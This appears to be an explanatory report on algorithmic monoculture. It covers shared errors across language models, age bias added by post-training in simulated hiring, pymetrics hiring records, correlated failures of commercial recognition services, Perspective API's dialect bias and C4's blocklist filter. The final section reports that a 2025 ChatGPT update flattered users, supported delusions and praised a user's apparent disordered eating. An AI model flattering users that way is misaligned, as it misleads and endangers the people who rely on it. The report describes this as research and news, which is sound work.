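| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |

Nearly every pair of models agreed more often than they would have by choosing at random. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, and Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement connecting the two. Such a comparison could alert a buyer to a dependence that neither supplier has disclosed, though it can't prove that one model derives from the other.

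Models from the same company agreed more often, by 6.6 percentage points on the Hugging Face leaderboard and 2.2 on Helm. Sharing a base architecture added 7.6 points on Hugging Face, where this information was available. Two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average also agreed on more of their errors than two average models did, by 13.5 points on Helm and 5 on Hugging Face. A company that buys a second strong model from a different supplier may therefore find that the two models share more errors than it expected.

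Shared errors are a problem for developers who use one model to grade another. If both models choose the same wrong answer, the grader marks it as correct. Kim and colleagues found that graders overstated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, especially models from the same company. The graders understated the accuracy of stronger models, because a grader can't give credit for a right answer to a question it got wrong itself.

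Kim and colleagues also had 20 models rate 60 CVs against 30 job descriptions. They rated 450 of these pairings by hand and treated the difference between a model's rating and their own as the model's error. Errors from typical models at different companies had a correlation of about 0.65. This may be an overestimate, because a wrong human rating would make all 20 models appear to have made the same mistake.

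They then used the ratings to simulate hiring, with 20 firms each interviewing the top quarter of applicants for the same job. If the firms had decided independently, about 0.3% of applicants would have received no interview. If every firm had used the same model, 75% would have received none. When the firms used different models, about 20% received none, roughly the share expected from five or six independent firms. Some of those applicants may have been unsuitable for the job.

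A second simulation gave each firm one place to fill, and its results largely matched Peng and Garg's theory of large markets. Applicants who got jobs were happiest with them when all firms used the same model. Sending 30 applications instead of one made an applicant about twice as likely to get a job when firms shared a model, but about seven times as likely when firms chose at random. Firms hired the best people when each used a recent model from a different company. These models shared more errors than randomly selected models did, but their greater accuracy outweighed this.

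The findings above all concern simulated markets. Bommasani and colleagues' 2026 hiring study covers real applicants. Among those who applied to ten positions screened by one vendor's algorithms, the algorithms recommended rejecting 4% from all ten.

### Hiring decisions before and after post-training

Most of these comparisons do not show when models become alike. To examine this, *Monocultural Biases* (Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona, 2026) compared ten models from different companies before and after post-training. The models included versions of Gemma, Qwen, Granite and Olmo, with between 14 and 35 billion parameters.

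In each test, a model read a job advertisement and two short candidate profiles and chose whom to interview. The researchers generated 760 pairs of candidates, ten for each of 76 occupations that usually require a bachelor's degree. They made eight versions of one candidate in each pair, all with the same qualifications. The name suggested a black or white man or woman, and the graduation date suggested an age of 22 to 35 or 45 to 58. Each model judged every version 20 times, with the order of the candidates reversed in half of the trials.

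Before post-training, the models on average chose older candidates 2.1 percentage points less often than younger ones with the same qualifications. Post-training widened this gap by 3.6 points. The gap grew in eight of the ten models, most in Granite 4, where it went from nothing to 10 points. It shrank slightly in Falcon H1 and Qwen 3.5. Changes in racial and gender bias were less consistent. On average, post-training moved choices towards black candidates by 1.5 points and towards female candidates by 1.1 points, but the racial shift disappeared when the researchers left out two models.

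Bone and colleagues counted a candidate as systemically rejected if at least nine of the ten models preferred the other candidate in most trials. This happened to 5.6% of candidates before post-training and 17.3% afterwards. The rates for the eight demographic groups ranged from 2.9% to 8.3% before and from 12.2% to 21.7% after. After post-training, the rate averaged 20.1% for older candidates and 14.5% for younger ones.

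Most of the overall increase came from agreement about qualifications. Measures of how well a candidate matched the job explained 9.3% of the variation in choices before post-training and 16.5% afterwards, while demographic traits explained about 1.5% both times. Each contest is between two candidates, so if all ten models reliably picked the better one, about half of the tested candidates would be rejected by all ten, and the measure would be close to 50%. A rise from 5.6% to 17.3% could therefore reflect better judgement.

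The starting point is also a little artificial, because few employers would screen CVs with a model that has had no post-training. In the early versions of Granite 4 and Moonlight, none of the three measures of fit had a significant effect on the choice. Such models disagree partly because they are hardly judging candidates on fit. The rate of systemic rejection also depends heavily on the prompt. When the researchers asked for a rating of one candidate at a time, the rates were below 1% before post-training and between 47% and 55% after it.

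The differences between groups are better evidence of bias, because every older candidate had a younger counterpart with the same qualifications. Bone and colleagues conclude that post-training made systemic rejection more unequal. The gap between the highest and lowest group rates did grow, from 5.4 to 9.5 points, but the ratio between those rates fell from about 2.9 to 1.8.

All ten post-trained models favoured younger candidates, by between 1 and 13 points. Even a modest bias can matter if all the available models have it. Human bias is less evenly spread. Bommasani and colleagues cite a study of American employers in which 21% of firms accounted for 46% of the racial bias in interview decisions, so an applicant who meets a biased employer has a good chance of finding a less biased one.

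### Whether this conflicts with the evidence on pretraining

These results don't necessarily contradict Itzhak and colleagues, who traced models' biases mainly to pretraining. Itzhak and colleagues asked what makes one model's biases differ from another's, whereas Bone and colleagues measured how much each model's bias changed during post-training. Post-training could increase an age bias in most models even if that bias originated in the pretraining text.

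The results for individual models give this some support. Of the five models that were most sensitive to candidates' skills before post-training, four already had an age gap of 3 to 6 points. None of the other five had a gap of more than about 2 points. Perhaps the tendency was already present in several models but had little effect until they learned to use the details of a CV. That can't be the whole explanation, because the gap roughly doubled in GLM 4 and Olmo 3, which were already using those details.

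Olmo's developer publishes versions from several stages of post-training, so Bone and colleagues could see when its bias grew. The age gap went from 5 to 10 points during supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns from example answers, and barely changed in later stages. The influence of qualifications also increased most during supervised fine-tuning. This result comes from only one model and doesn't show whether the examples themselves favoured younger people. To find out, researchers could post-train several base models on the same examples and see whether they all developed the same bias.

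### How much agreement to expect

Another worry is that AI decisions vary too much. Several models can be equally accurate overall and still disagree about a particular person, which researchers call model multiplicity. That person's outcome then depends on which model the decision-maker happened to choose. Gorecki and Hardt (2025), in *Monoculture or Multiplicity*, point out that this worry is at odds with the worry about monoculture, because models in a strict monoculture would not disagree. They tested 50 language models with 1 billion to 141 billion parameters, and the results fell between the two extremes. The models were similar, but changing the prompt produced some diversity.

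Deciding whether models agree too much requires a view of how much they ought to agree. In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026), Jo, Garg and Raghavan argue that there is no neutral answer. (Garg also worked on the study of correlated errors, and Raghavan on the original model of monoculture.)

Suppose two models each answer 60% of a test's questions correctly. If their successes were independent, both would be right on 36% of the questions and both wrong on 16%, so they would agree on 52%. Now suppose that half of the questions are easy, and each model gets 90% of them right, while the other half are hard, and each gets 30% right. The models still score 60% overall and still make independent errors on questions of each kind. But they now succeed or fail together much more often:

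| Questions | Both right | Both wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 81% | 1% | 82% |
| Hard | 9% | 49% | 58% |
| All | 45% | 25% | 70% |

The two kinds of question fully explain why the models agree 70% of the time instead of the 52% expected from their overall scores. Someone who knew only those scores might conclude that the models had something in common.

Kim and colleagues partly avoided this problem by looking only at questions that both models got wrong. But some wrong answers are more tempting than others. Suppose a question has three wrong answers, and a model that gets it wrong picks the most tempting one 75% of the time and each of the others 12.5% of the time. Two such models would choose the same wrong answer 59% of the time even if they decided independently, which is close to the 60% that Kim and colleagues found on Helm.

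Jo and colleagues reanalysed both leaderboards with a standard method from educational testing, called item response theory. It gives each model an ability θ and each question a difficulty, and estimates the chance of a correct response as

Φ(aθ + d),

where d is higher for easier questions, a is how strongly ability affects the result, and Φ converts the total into a probability. They treated each possible answer as a separate item, so the method could also allow for tempting wrong answers. Any correlation left after this adjustment counts as excess agreement. Most of the apparent excess disappeared, and for some pairs of models it became slightly negative.

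A lack of excess agreement doesn't prove that the models are independent. The method estimates each question's difficulty from the models' mistakes, so if every model has the same weakness, the affected questions just appear difficult. When Jo and colleagues analysed only OpenAI's models on Helm, they found almost no excess agreement, although those models probably have much in common. The excess appeared when they added other companies' models, some of which could answer the questions that OpenAI's models got wrong.

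They also prove that a sufficiently flexible baseline can explain away any amount of agreement. If ten hiring models all reject the same applicant, an analyst can always say that the applicant belongs to a type that each model rejects with certainty. Given that type, the ten decisions are independent by definition. Statistics alone can't settle whether the type reasonably describes the applicant or is just another name for a fault the models share.

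Jo and colleagues recommend trying several plausible baselines and investigating any differences. When they did this for Helm, they could not tell whether the models were independent or formed a monoculture too uniform to detect. For Hugging Face, they conclude that some monoculture exists. The models formed two clusters that matched their makers and model families better than they matched skills such as mathematics or reading.

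The dispute affects some findings more than others. The 60% agreement on Helm depends heavily on the baseline. The effect of shared training data and the difference between older and younger candidates are more secure, because in both cases the researchers changed one thing and kept task difficulty the same.

### Models compared with people

Another option is to use people as the baseline. *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) cites a study by Houser and colleagues in which language models' judgements of CVs were more alike than those of human resources professionals. In their own experiment, Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues asked 16 language models and 301 people to name things such as a city, a colour or a flower. These questions have no right answer, so agreement can't come from ability or from some questions being harder to get right.

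One group of participants only had to give a valid answer. A second group could earn a reward by matching another participant's answer, and a third by giving a different one. The rewards were real money for the people, but for the models they existed only in the instructions. The table shows how often two participants gave the same answer.

| | No reward for matching or differing | Reward for matching | Reward for differing |
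|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 14% | 31% | 4% |
| Two different models | 36% | 52% | 8% |
| Two copies of one model | 58% | 72% | 27% |

The models responded to the incentive to differ, but copies of the same model still matched nearly seven times as often as people did. The effect varied widely between models. Agreement among copies of DeepSeek-R1 fell from 65% to 11%, while agreement among copies of Gemma 3 stayed above 90%.

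The models could diverge more than they did by default. When the researchers told them to list up to 100 valid answers and then pick one at random, copies of a model agreed only 12% of the time. Making the models' output more random also reduced agreement, as did telling them to play people with different ages and occupations, but people still diverged more. Pairing two different models instead of two copies reduced agreement from 27% to 8%, which is still twice the rate for people.

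Firms could make worse hires if their AI systems rely on the same information. Ballestero and colleagues give an example in which two firms use AI to screen applicants, half of whom are highly productive. Each AI can read either CVs or cover letters, which are equally informative. If both read the same documents, 69% of the people hired are highly productive. If one reads CVs and the other reads letters, the figure is 73%.

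### Consensus in a simulated market

Even if models start with the same preference, prices and limited capacity may lead them to make different choices. *When Shippers Become Algorithms* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026) tested this in a simulated freight market with 20 carriers and 50 AI agents, each acting for a company with goods to send. Every day for 30 days, each agent ranked three carriers, and its load went to the first one with room. Carriers raised their prices when they turned loads away, and customers' ratings accumulated over time.

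The agents converged on the first day. In the main version, which used a GPT model, the most popular carrier received 14 to 37 of the 50 first choices. The same carrier came first when the researchers switched to Claude or Gemini and kept the same set of carriers. The agreement may reflect a sensible choice rather than a shared quirk, because in the example they describe, the favourite was the cheapest of the highly reliable established carriers. Without human shippers for comparison, it is hard to say how much of the agreement was excessive.

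Most of the consensus did not last. The three most popular carriers received 79% of first choices on the first day but only 42% by the end of the month, compared with 18% if the agents had chosen at random. In one run, the favourite's share fell from 74% to about 12%. Slower price changes delayed this decline but did not prevent it, so the main cause was that full carriers had to turn customers away. This also gave new, unrated carriers work and a chance to earn ratings. The adjustment nearly doubled what shippers paid on average.

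Some markets stayed concentrated. The top three carriers' final share ranged from about a third to more than 60% across ten runs of the main version and similar numbers of runs with other rating systems. Showing the agents how much room each carrier had left reduced the average share from 46% to 29% and doubled the shippers' gains. Using models from different companies doesn't spread demand much if they all prefer the same carrier. Mixing models from the three companies reduced the average only to 41%, and that drop could be due to chance in so few runs.

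The carriers' capacity limits had the same effect as the fixed number of jobs in Hedden and Raghavan's defence of monoculture. Once a favourite carrier is full, everyone else has to choose another. Content filters have no such limit, so this correction wouldn't occur with them.

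## Records of deployed hiring and recognition systems

Vendors of hiring software rarely let outsiders see their records, so much of the evidence on shared hiring algorithms comes from simulations. The main exception is *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, for which Bommasani and colleagues obtained data from the vendor pymetrics. The records run from December 2018 to December 2022 and cover about 4.2 million applications from 3.4 million people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers, mostly large companies. Under its agreement with the researchers, pymetrics could not edit or veto the findings.

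### One vendor with many models

Pymetrics assesses applicants using 12 or 16 online games instead of CVs. The games are designed to measure traits such as risk-taking, processing speed and altruism. For each client, pymetrics trains a model to distinguish, from their gameplay, at least 50 of the client's current employees in the role from a random selection of people in the pymetrics database. An applicant who plays like the employees gets a score above 0.5 and a recommendation.

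On average, the models do not recommend 41.8% of applications. A typical position attracts about 2,400 applications, too many for people to read, so Bommasani and colleagues count the lack of a recommendation as a rejection. They could not see whom the employers interviewed or hired.

Most employers therefore had their own model, so this is only a partial monoculture. But pymetrics built all the models in the same way, and 12 of the games are the same for every position. It also stores each person's results and reuses them for 330 days. Someone who applies to a bank in March and a manufacturer in June plays those games once, and both employers' models use the same results. The models may reach different decisions if one favours caution and the other favours speed. If they weigh the results similarly, they will probably reach the same decision, and an applicant who played badly after a poor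 night's sleep could be rejected for both jobs.

The researchers also found 42 models in use at more than one company. These models connected 142 pairs of employers, but very few people applied to both employers in a pair. People who apply to two pymetrics clients usually get two scores calculated from the same game results. In *Largest study of AI hiring algorithms to date finds ‘clear racial disparities’*, a news report on the study, Lichtenberg (2026) describes them as getting "the same score, twice", which is true only in the rare cases where both clients use the same model.

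### The four-fifths rule

American law can hold an employer responsible for a hiring practice that disproportionately excludes a racial group, even unintentionally. Lawyers call this disparate impact. The employer can defend the practice by showing that the job requires it. In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* (2026), Burrows, a former chair of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, describes this as the basic test for any screening device, including AI tools.

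The EEOC's usual first check is the four-fifths rule. A group's selection rate is the share of its applicants who pass the screening, and its impact ratio is that rate divided by the rate of the most successful group. A position shows adverse impact if the ratio is below 0.8 and the difference is too large to put down to chance. The test for chance uses

z = (s₁ − s₂) / √[p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)],

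where s₁ and s₂ are the two groups' selection rates, n₁ and n₂ are their numbers of applicants, and p is the selection rate of both groups combined. The difference counts as significant if z is at least 1.96.

Suppose a model recommends 60% of 400 white applicants and 45% of 100 Black applicants. The impact ratio is 0.75 and z is 2.7, so the position shows adverse impact. With only 40 Black applicants and the same rates, z would be 1.8 and the position would pass. The rule can therefore miss a large gap at a position with few applicants from one group.

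Adverse impact is a reason to investigate but doesn't prove that an employer broke the law. It may also be losing legal weight in the United States. A 2025 executive order put disparate-impact liability under scrutiny, and Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the EEOC has sent the White House a proposal to rescind decades-old hiring guidelines for review.

### Disparities hidden by averages

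Pymetrics had published an analysis that pooled all its clients' applicants and found no adverse impact. Bommasani and colleagues got the same result when they pooled their data. The models recommended 52.5% of applications from Black people and 58.3% of those from white people, an impact ratio of 0.90. The researchers then tested each position separately, which is how American guidelines apply the rule. Testing hundreds of positions will flag some by chance, so they also applied a standard statistical correction.

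| Group | Pooled selection rate | Positions tested | Positions with adverse impact on the group | Share of the group's applications that went to those positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 52.5% | 772 | 82 (10.62%) | 25.87% |
| Asian | 53.3% | 883 | 47 (5.32%) | 14.74% |
| Hispanic | 56.8% | 748 | 6 (0.80%) | 1.56% |
| White | 58.3% | 877 | 4 (0.46%) | 0.82% |

Without the correction, 136 positions would have shown adverse impact on Black applicants instead of 82. The share of applications affected is larger than the share of positions because these positions attracted more applicants than most, perhaps partly because gaps are easier to detect when there are many applicants. If the models had recommended Black and Asian applicants for the affected positions at the same rate as the most successful group, about 11,500 more applications from Black people and 29,300 more from Asian people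 would have gone forward.

Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026), a summary by the researchers, gives an example of how pooling results across positions can hide racial gaps. Suppose the models recommend 80% of Black applicants for warehouse jobs and 40% for finance jobs, but 60% of white applicants for both. If equal numbers apply for each, both groups have a pooled rate of 60%, although the impact ratio for Black applicants in finance is only 0.67. The actual data contained few such complete reversals, since only four positions had an adverse impact on white applicants. Pooling probably hid large gaps at some positions mainly by averaging them with small gaps at others.

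The vendor, Pymetrics, had tried to prevent this by adjusting each model to reduce bias before releasing it. Outside researchers whom it funded confirmed that it had done so for the seven models they inspected. A model that passes a check during training can still produce a gap later if the applicants differ from the people in the check.

In an interview with the researchers (Smith, 2026, *Q&A*), Sarah Bana guesses that behaviour in the games acts as a proxy for race. For example, one game measures risk tolerance by having people pop balloons, and someone living near the poverty line may have learned to be more careful than someone who has never missed a meal. She also points out that the models learn from each firm's current employees, who may not be very diverse.

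About nine in ten of the positions tested showed no adverse impact on Black applicants, although some of these probably had too few Black applicants for a gap to be significant. The results would have been more uniform if the shared games had passed the same racial bias equally to every client's model. The size of the gap seems to have depended a lot on which employees a client chose as examples and how its model weighted the games.

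The study also can't show whether pymetrics made hiring more or less biased, because there are no records of the same employers hiring without it. Stanford HAI wrote in its summary that the tools "increase racial bias", but Bana says in the interview that the paper contains no causal evidence. As a rough comparison, Bommasani and colleagues cite Kline and colleagues, who sent fictional applications to American employers and found discrimination against distinctively Black names at 7% of positions. That figure isn't directly comparable with 10.62%, because the fictional applicants had similar qualifications, while the qualifications of people who applied through pymetrics may have differed.

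About 60% of applicants did not report their race, and fewer than half of the 1,746 positions had enough data to test for adverse impact on Black applicants. Bommasani and colleagues therefore expect they undercounted the affected positions and people. The effect on the percentages is harder to predict, since people who report their race may differ from those who don't. The adverse impact rule may also exaggerate some gaps because it compares each group with the group that did best at that position, and when numbers are small, that group often did best partly by chance.

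### People rejected for every position

Of the 35,712 people who applied to exactly four positions, 10% received no recommendation. Of the 522 who applied to exactly ten, 4% (about 21 people) received none. These rates of systemic rejection were significantly higher than expected if the decisions were independent, as were the rates for every other number of applications the researchers tested.

If every position independently rejected the average 41.8% of applicants, about 3% of people who applied to four positions would be rejected from all of them, as would about 0.02% of those who applied to ten. If frequent applicants chose positions that reject half of their applicants, the figures would be about 6% and 0.1%. The observed rate is about 1.5 to 3 times these rough estimates for four applications, and at least 40 times for ten. Bommasani and colleagues calculated their baseline more precisely,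 from the rejection rates of the positions each person applied to.

placementist's *Fear-farming the Stanford AI hiring study [debunk]*, on a recruiter's website, objects that this kind of rejection barely exists in the data, because 84% of people applied to one position and only 0.02% applied to ten. The figure for ten applications depends on very few people. The figure for four is more reliable, and about 3,600 people in that group alone received no recommendation. The number of applications per person is also low partly because the records come from only one vendor. Most of these people had probably applied for other jobs that pymetrics did not screen, and the researchers couldn't observe those results.

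The rates may exceed the baseline because the models give similar weight to the same games, or because a single poor performance counts against a person in later applications. Some people may also have been unsuitable for all the jobs they wanted. Bommasani and colleagues can't separate these explanations because they had no independent measure of applicants' suitability or of how well the games predict success at work. Comparing people who reapplied within 330 days with people who waited and played again would show how much the stored results matter.

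Recommending one applicant doesn't prevent a model from recommending another, so the argument that monoculture cannot change a fixed number of jobs does not explain this excess. That argument may still apply to the employers' final choices.

### A comparison with 108 firms

Bommasani and colleagues looked for the same pattern in a study by Kline and colleagues, which covered employers that did not all depend on one vendor. In this correspondence study, Kline and colleagues sent about 83,000 fictional applications to 108 large American companies between October 2019 and April 2021 and recorded the responses. Roughly a quarter of the applications led to a callback. The table shows how often a fictional applicant received no callbacks.

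| Number of applications | Baseline of independence | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 57.7% | 58.2% |
| 4 | 33.3% | 28.9% |
| 10 | 6.4% | 3.2% |
| 15 | 1.6% | 1.9% |
| 20 | 0.4% | 0.5% |

The baseline fits well, with no statistically significant difference between the two sets of figures. Bommasani and colleagues suggest that the excess in the pymetrics data may therefore be specific to screening by one vendor.

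The design of the correspondence study makes this conclusion less certain. Kline and colleagues made their fictional applicants about equally appealing, apart from traits such as race and age whose effects they wanted to measure. Even if all 108 firms had identical standards, no applicant would have been much more likely than another to fail everywhere. Real applicants differ far more, so the same firms might well have exceeded the baseline with them. Bommasani and colleagues also treated applications as coming from one person if they matched on name, race, age group and several other traits, even though their home addresses differed.

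The correspondence study was also narrower, covering only entry-level jobs in the United States, while the pymetrics data include senior jobs and applicants from many countries. The comparison shows that the baseline can describe real hiring decisions when applicants are similar, but not how much of the excess at pymetrics comes from having a single vendor.

### How many applications it takes

People might be rejected everywhere they apply because they apply for the wrong jobs. Bommasani and colleagues could test this because a pymetrics model always produces the same output for the same input. They had pymetrics run the stored results of 1,000 randomly chosen applicants through 495 models, which produced usable scores for 939 people. Each received a recommendation from at least 52 models, or about 11%.

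Nobody applies for every kind of job, so the researchers also simulated a more realistic search. They gave each person a set of plausible models, which included the models that had assessed that person and any others that had an applicant in common with those. The average set contained 145 models. When they drew models at random from each set, the share of people who received no recommendation fell below 0.1% after 25 applications. It would have taken ten if the models' decisions had been independent.

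This is much better than a complete monoculture, in which further applications would never help. But applicants needed two and a half times as many applications to get the same protection as they would from independent decisions. Those recommended by the fewest models would need even more. Someone recommended by only 52 of the 495 models would have about a 6% chance of receiving no recommendations after applying to 25 models at random, and would need about 60 applications to bring that chance below 0.1%. A recommendation also only means that a recruiter will consider the applicant, and it may be for a job the applicant doesn't want.

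These numbers may not hold for other vendors. HireVue is much larger than pymetrics, and more than 60% of the Fortune 100 used its algorithms in 2023, but Bommasani and colleagues had no data from it. The pymetrics records end just as chatbots were becoming popular, so they don't cover employers that screen CVs with language models. Those employers wouldn't share stored game results, but they might share an upstream model, which most pymetrics clients did not.

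### Commercial recognition services

An earlier study found shared failures among services from competing companies. In *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (2023), Toups, Bommasani and colleagues used tests that other researchers had run on commercial services every year from 2020 to 2022. There were three tasks, with three competing services for each:

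- Google, Microsoft and Face++ identified emotions in photographs of faces.
- IBM, Google and Microsoft recognised spoken words.
- Google, Amazon and Baidu judged whether reviews were positive or negative.

On all eleven datasets, the three services failed together more often than they would have if their errors were independent. The table gives four examples.

| Test | Error rates of the three services | Expected rate of failure by all three | Observed rate |
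|---|---|---|---|
| Emotions in faces (AFNET) | 27.7%, 31.7%, 35.9% | 3.2% | 17.8% |
| Spoken digits (DIGIT) | 21.7%, 25.9%, 47.2% | 2.7% | 12.9% |
| Film reviews (IMDB) | 13.6%, 21.9%, 48.4% | 1.4% | 4.3% |
| Takeaway reviews (WAIMAI) | 11.0%, 15.1%, 18.1% | 0.3% | 6.5% |

All three services failed together at a rate that was often about half the error rate of the best service. When the best service made a mistake, there was roughly an even chance that both of its competitors had also failed, so switching to another service would often not have helped.

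Toups and colleagues also measured what happened when a service improved. Between 2020 and 2021, Amazon reduced its error rate on takeaway reviews by 2.5 percentage points. Both competitors had also failed on 36.7% of the reviews that Amazon originally got wrong, but on only 11.6% of those it later corrected. Amazon corrected 78 reviews that all three services had got wrong, but it also made 78 new mistakes on reviews that the other two were already getting wrong, so the number that all three got wrong did not fall.

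The pattern was similar across all the improvements in the data. Inputs that both competitors had gotten wrong made up 27% of the mistakes a service could have corrected, but only about 10% of those it did correct. Services that got worse made a disproportionate number of their new mistakes on inputs their competitors were already getting wrong. A buyer who saw only each service's average accuracy would not have noticed either pattern.

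Differences in difficulty could again explain some of this without a shared model. Toups and colleagues tested this by dividing inputs into an easy group and a hard group and assuming independent errors within each. To fit the data, about a quarter of the inputs had to be roughly 3.5 times as hard as average. Under those assumptions, three services with error rates of 10% would all fail on about 1.1% of inputs, more than ten times the ordinary baseline of 0.1%.

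Toups and colleagues consider such differences in difficulty extreme. They also found that how hard the inputs were for people explained only part of the result. In one dataset, ten people had labelled the emotion in each photograph, and the services failed together more often when those people disagreed. But the services also failed together more often than the baseline on photographs where everyone agreed. An input that people find easy can still be hard for all the services if those services learned from similar data.

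The researchers could not test for a common source because, as Stanford HAI's *When AI Systems Systemically Fail* (2023) reports, they had no information about the services' training data or underlying models. They also did not know who used the services, and they tested on standard datasets rather than actual customers. The study therefore establishes that competing products had many failures in common, but not whether an upstream model caused them or how many people they affected.

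Toups and colleagues also compared models with people, using 656 photographs of skin lesions that two models and two dermatologists had each classified as malignant or benign. Biopsies provided the correct answers. Both pairs were right or wrong together more often than the baseline predicts, and the dermatologists more so than the models. Replacing models with human experts would therefore not necessarily make errors more independent.

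However, the models' shared errors differed by skin tone. Both models failed together 8.2 percentage points more often than the baseline predicts for the darkest skin, and 1.5 points less often for the lightest. A second opinion from the other model was therefore less useful for patients with dark skin. The dermatologists' shared errors showed no significant difference by skin tone, so a second dermatologist's opinion was about equally independent for everyone.

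## Case reports of shared filters and changes made upstream

A case report can prove that a bias can spread from one model, filter or dataset to many products, but not how often this happens, because people write about the changes that caused trouble and seldom about those that had no effect downstream. Even the best-known cases have gaps. Good records may exist of how many sites used a filter, but not of what happened to the people whose posts it scored. In other cases, a chatbot's behaviour is well documented, but nobody checked whether other companies' products changed too.

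### One toxicity score for many websites

In 2017, Jigsaw, a unit of Google, released Perspective API, a service that rates how toxic a piece of text is. To build such a tool, developers ask people to mark toxic comments, then train a model to predict how likely readers are to object to a new one. A website sends each comment to the model and gets back a score between 0 and 1. All sites get the same score for the same comment, but each chooses its own threshold. One site might hide everything above 0.8, while another sends anything above 0.6 to a moderator.

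In June 2017 The New York Times announced that it would use the tool to open most of its articles to comments. By 2021 Jigsaw was processing about 500 million requests a day, according to OODA Loop, a technology news site. Smaller communities also used the tool, for example through a plug-in for the forum software Discourse that flags posts with high scores.

Several studies found that Perspective's toxicity scores rise with the use of African American English, a set of varieties of English with their own grammar and pronunciation. *RealToxicityPrompts* (2020), a test of how often language models write toxic text, uses Perspective for its scores and also reports how they relate to dialect. The likelihood that a passage was in African American English correlated with its score at 0.16 for the openings of web passages and 0.21 for their continuations, so dialect accounts for only about 3% to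 4% of the variation in scores.

A small difference between groups' average scores can matter a lot when a site hides comments above a threshold. Suppose one group's comments average 0.30 and another's 0.35, and both sets of scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.15. A site that hides everything above 0.6 would hide 2.3% of the first group's comments and 4.8% of the second's.

A correlation doesn't prove that the scores are wrong, since the passages may differ in content. *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021) compares Perspective's scores with ratings from different kinds of people. For posts in African American English, the scores were closer to the ratings of people who care more about "proper" English. They were also slightly closer to white people's ratings, though this could be due to chance. Perspective tended to underestimate the toxicity of posts hostile to Black people,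 as did people who held more racist beliefs. Perspective seems to have learned some readers' idea of offensive speech better than others'.

*Toxic Bias* (2023) provides the clearest evidence that Perspective's score can depend on something other than content. It reports that Perspective rated German text as more toxic than text in any other language tested. This was true of both Twitter conversations and randomly chosen Wikipedia summaries, which contain little that readers would object to.

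Jigsaw corrected some faults in Perspective. *Not Judging a User by Their Cover* (2020) reports that in August 2017 "I am a woman" scored twice as high for toxicity as "I am a man", and that three years later there were large but incomplete improvements. Such a correction reaches every site that uses the service. The dialect problem was harder to remove. *A Comprehensive View of the Biases of Toxicity and Sentiment Analysis Methods* (2024) compares Perspective with five other tools on four sets of written and spoken English and finds that most are still biased. In one example, a message containing "The police murder us" scored as more toxic than "African-Americans deserve to die respectfully".

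Switching to another tool may not help. The open model toxic-bert was trained on rated comments published by Jigsaw. In *How AI Fails* (2025), it gave posts in African American English an average toxicity score of 0.279, compared with 0.148 for posts in standard American English. The two sets contained different posts, so more swearing in one of them could explain part of the gap.

Perspective is still running, but Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives 31 December 2026 as its last day and offers no direct help with moving to another service. Jigsaw says that AI has advanced and fewer people need a separate moderation tool. On *Discourse Google Perspective API*, the plug-in's support page, users discuss replacing it with general-purpose language models such as Gemini. If many sites do the same, they may again share a filter, and that filter would also write text for other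 products.

The evidence shows that one biased score was available to a very large number of sites, but not how many comments those sites wrongly hid or whether the same people lost comments on several of them. Finding out would require the sites' own moderation records.

### A word list applied to training text

Filters also determine what text a model learns from. Google researchers built the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus, or C4, from a copy of the web made in April 2019. To remove offensive material, they deleted every page that contained any word on a public list of "bad" words. The list was originally meant to keep those words out of a search engine's automatic suggestions. Wrongly blocking a word does little harm there, because users can type it themselves, but in C4 a single use of "sex" was enough to delete a whole page.

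Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, compared versions of C4 with and without this step. The list reduced the corpus from 395 million pages to 365 million, and from 198 billion tokens (words and parts of words) to 156 billion. It removed 8% of the pages but 21% of the text, presumably because longer pages are more likely to contain a listed word.

The list deleted much text that it was not meant to catch. When Dodge and colleagues grouped 100,000 deleted pages by subject, only 31% were in largely sexual groups. Other groups covered science, medicine, law and politics. The list was more likely to delete pages mentioning a sexual orientation than pages mentioning a race or ethnicity. The researchers read a sample and judged that 22% of the deleted pages mentioning "lesbian" and 36% of those mentioning "gay" were not offensive or sexual, including some that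 discussed same-sex marriage.

They also used software to guess which variety of English each page was in:

| Variety of English | Share of its pages that the list removed | Share of pages in the finished corpus |
|---|---|---|
| African American | 42% | 0.07% |
| Hispanic-aligned | 32% | 0.09% |
| White-aligned | 6.2% | 97.8% |
| Other | 7.2% | about 2% |

The software learned these varieties from tweets, so it may be less accurate on ordinary web pages. It also classifies the text, not the person who wrote it.

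The word list was not the main reason that C4 contains so little African American English. These figures imply that dropping the list would have raised the share, but only to about 0.11%. Few of the original pages may have been in this variety, and C4's makers may have removed some of those when they deleted every page that language-detection software was less than 99% sure was English.

The route from the list to later models is well documented. Developers trained T5 and the Switch Transformer, two of the largest English language models of their time, on C4. Others then fine-tuned T5 to make UnifiedQA, a question-answering model. Someone who built a product on UnifiedQA would have depended on the word list without choosing it.

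The effect of the missing text on those models is less clear. Dodge and colleagues expect that models trained without it will handle text by and about minorities badly, but they did not test this by training models with and without the list. They did find a possible link between C4 and a different bias. UnifiedQA tended to choose Jewish people over Arab people in questions that implied something good, and the reverse in questions that implied something bad. In C4, 73.2% of the emotionally loaded words near "Jewish" were positive, compared with 65.7% near "Arab". Dodge and colleagues state that they have not shown that this difference caused UnifiedQA's bias.

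"Documenting Large Webtext Corpora" (Dodge et al., 2021) recommends against using word blocklists to build training corpora, and its release included a version of C4 that keeps the documents the blocklist had removed. Developers can train new models on that version, but this does not change models already trained on the filtered text.

### An update that made ChatGPT flatter its users

In April 2025 OpenAI updated the GPT-4o model behind ChatGPT, and the new version praised and agreed with users far too readily. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) describes widespread reports of the chatbot supporting delusions and destructive ideas. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* recounts a case Bloomberg reported, in which ChatGPT praised the hunger of a user who was pretending to have an eating disorder.

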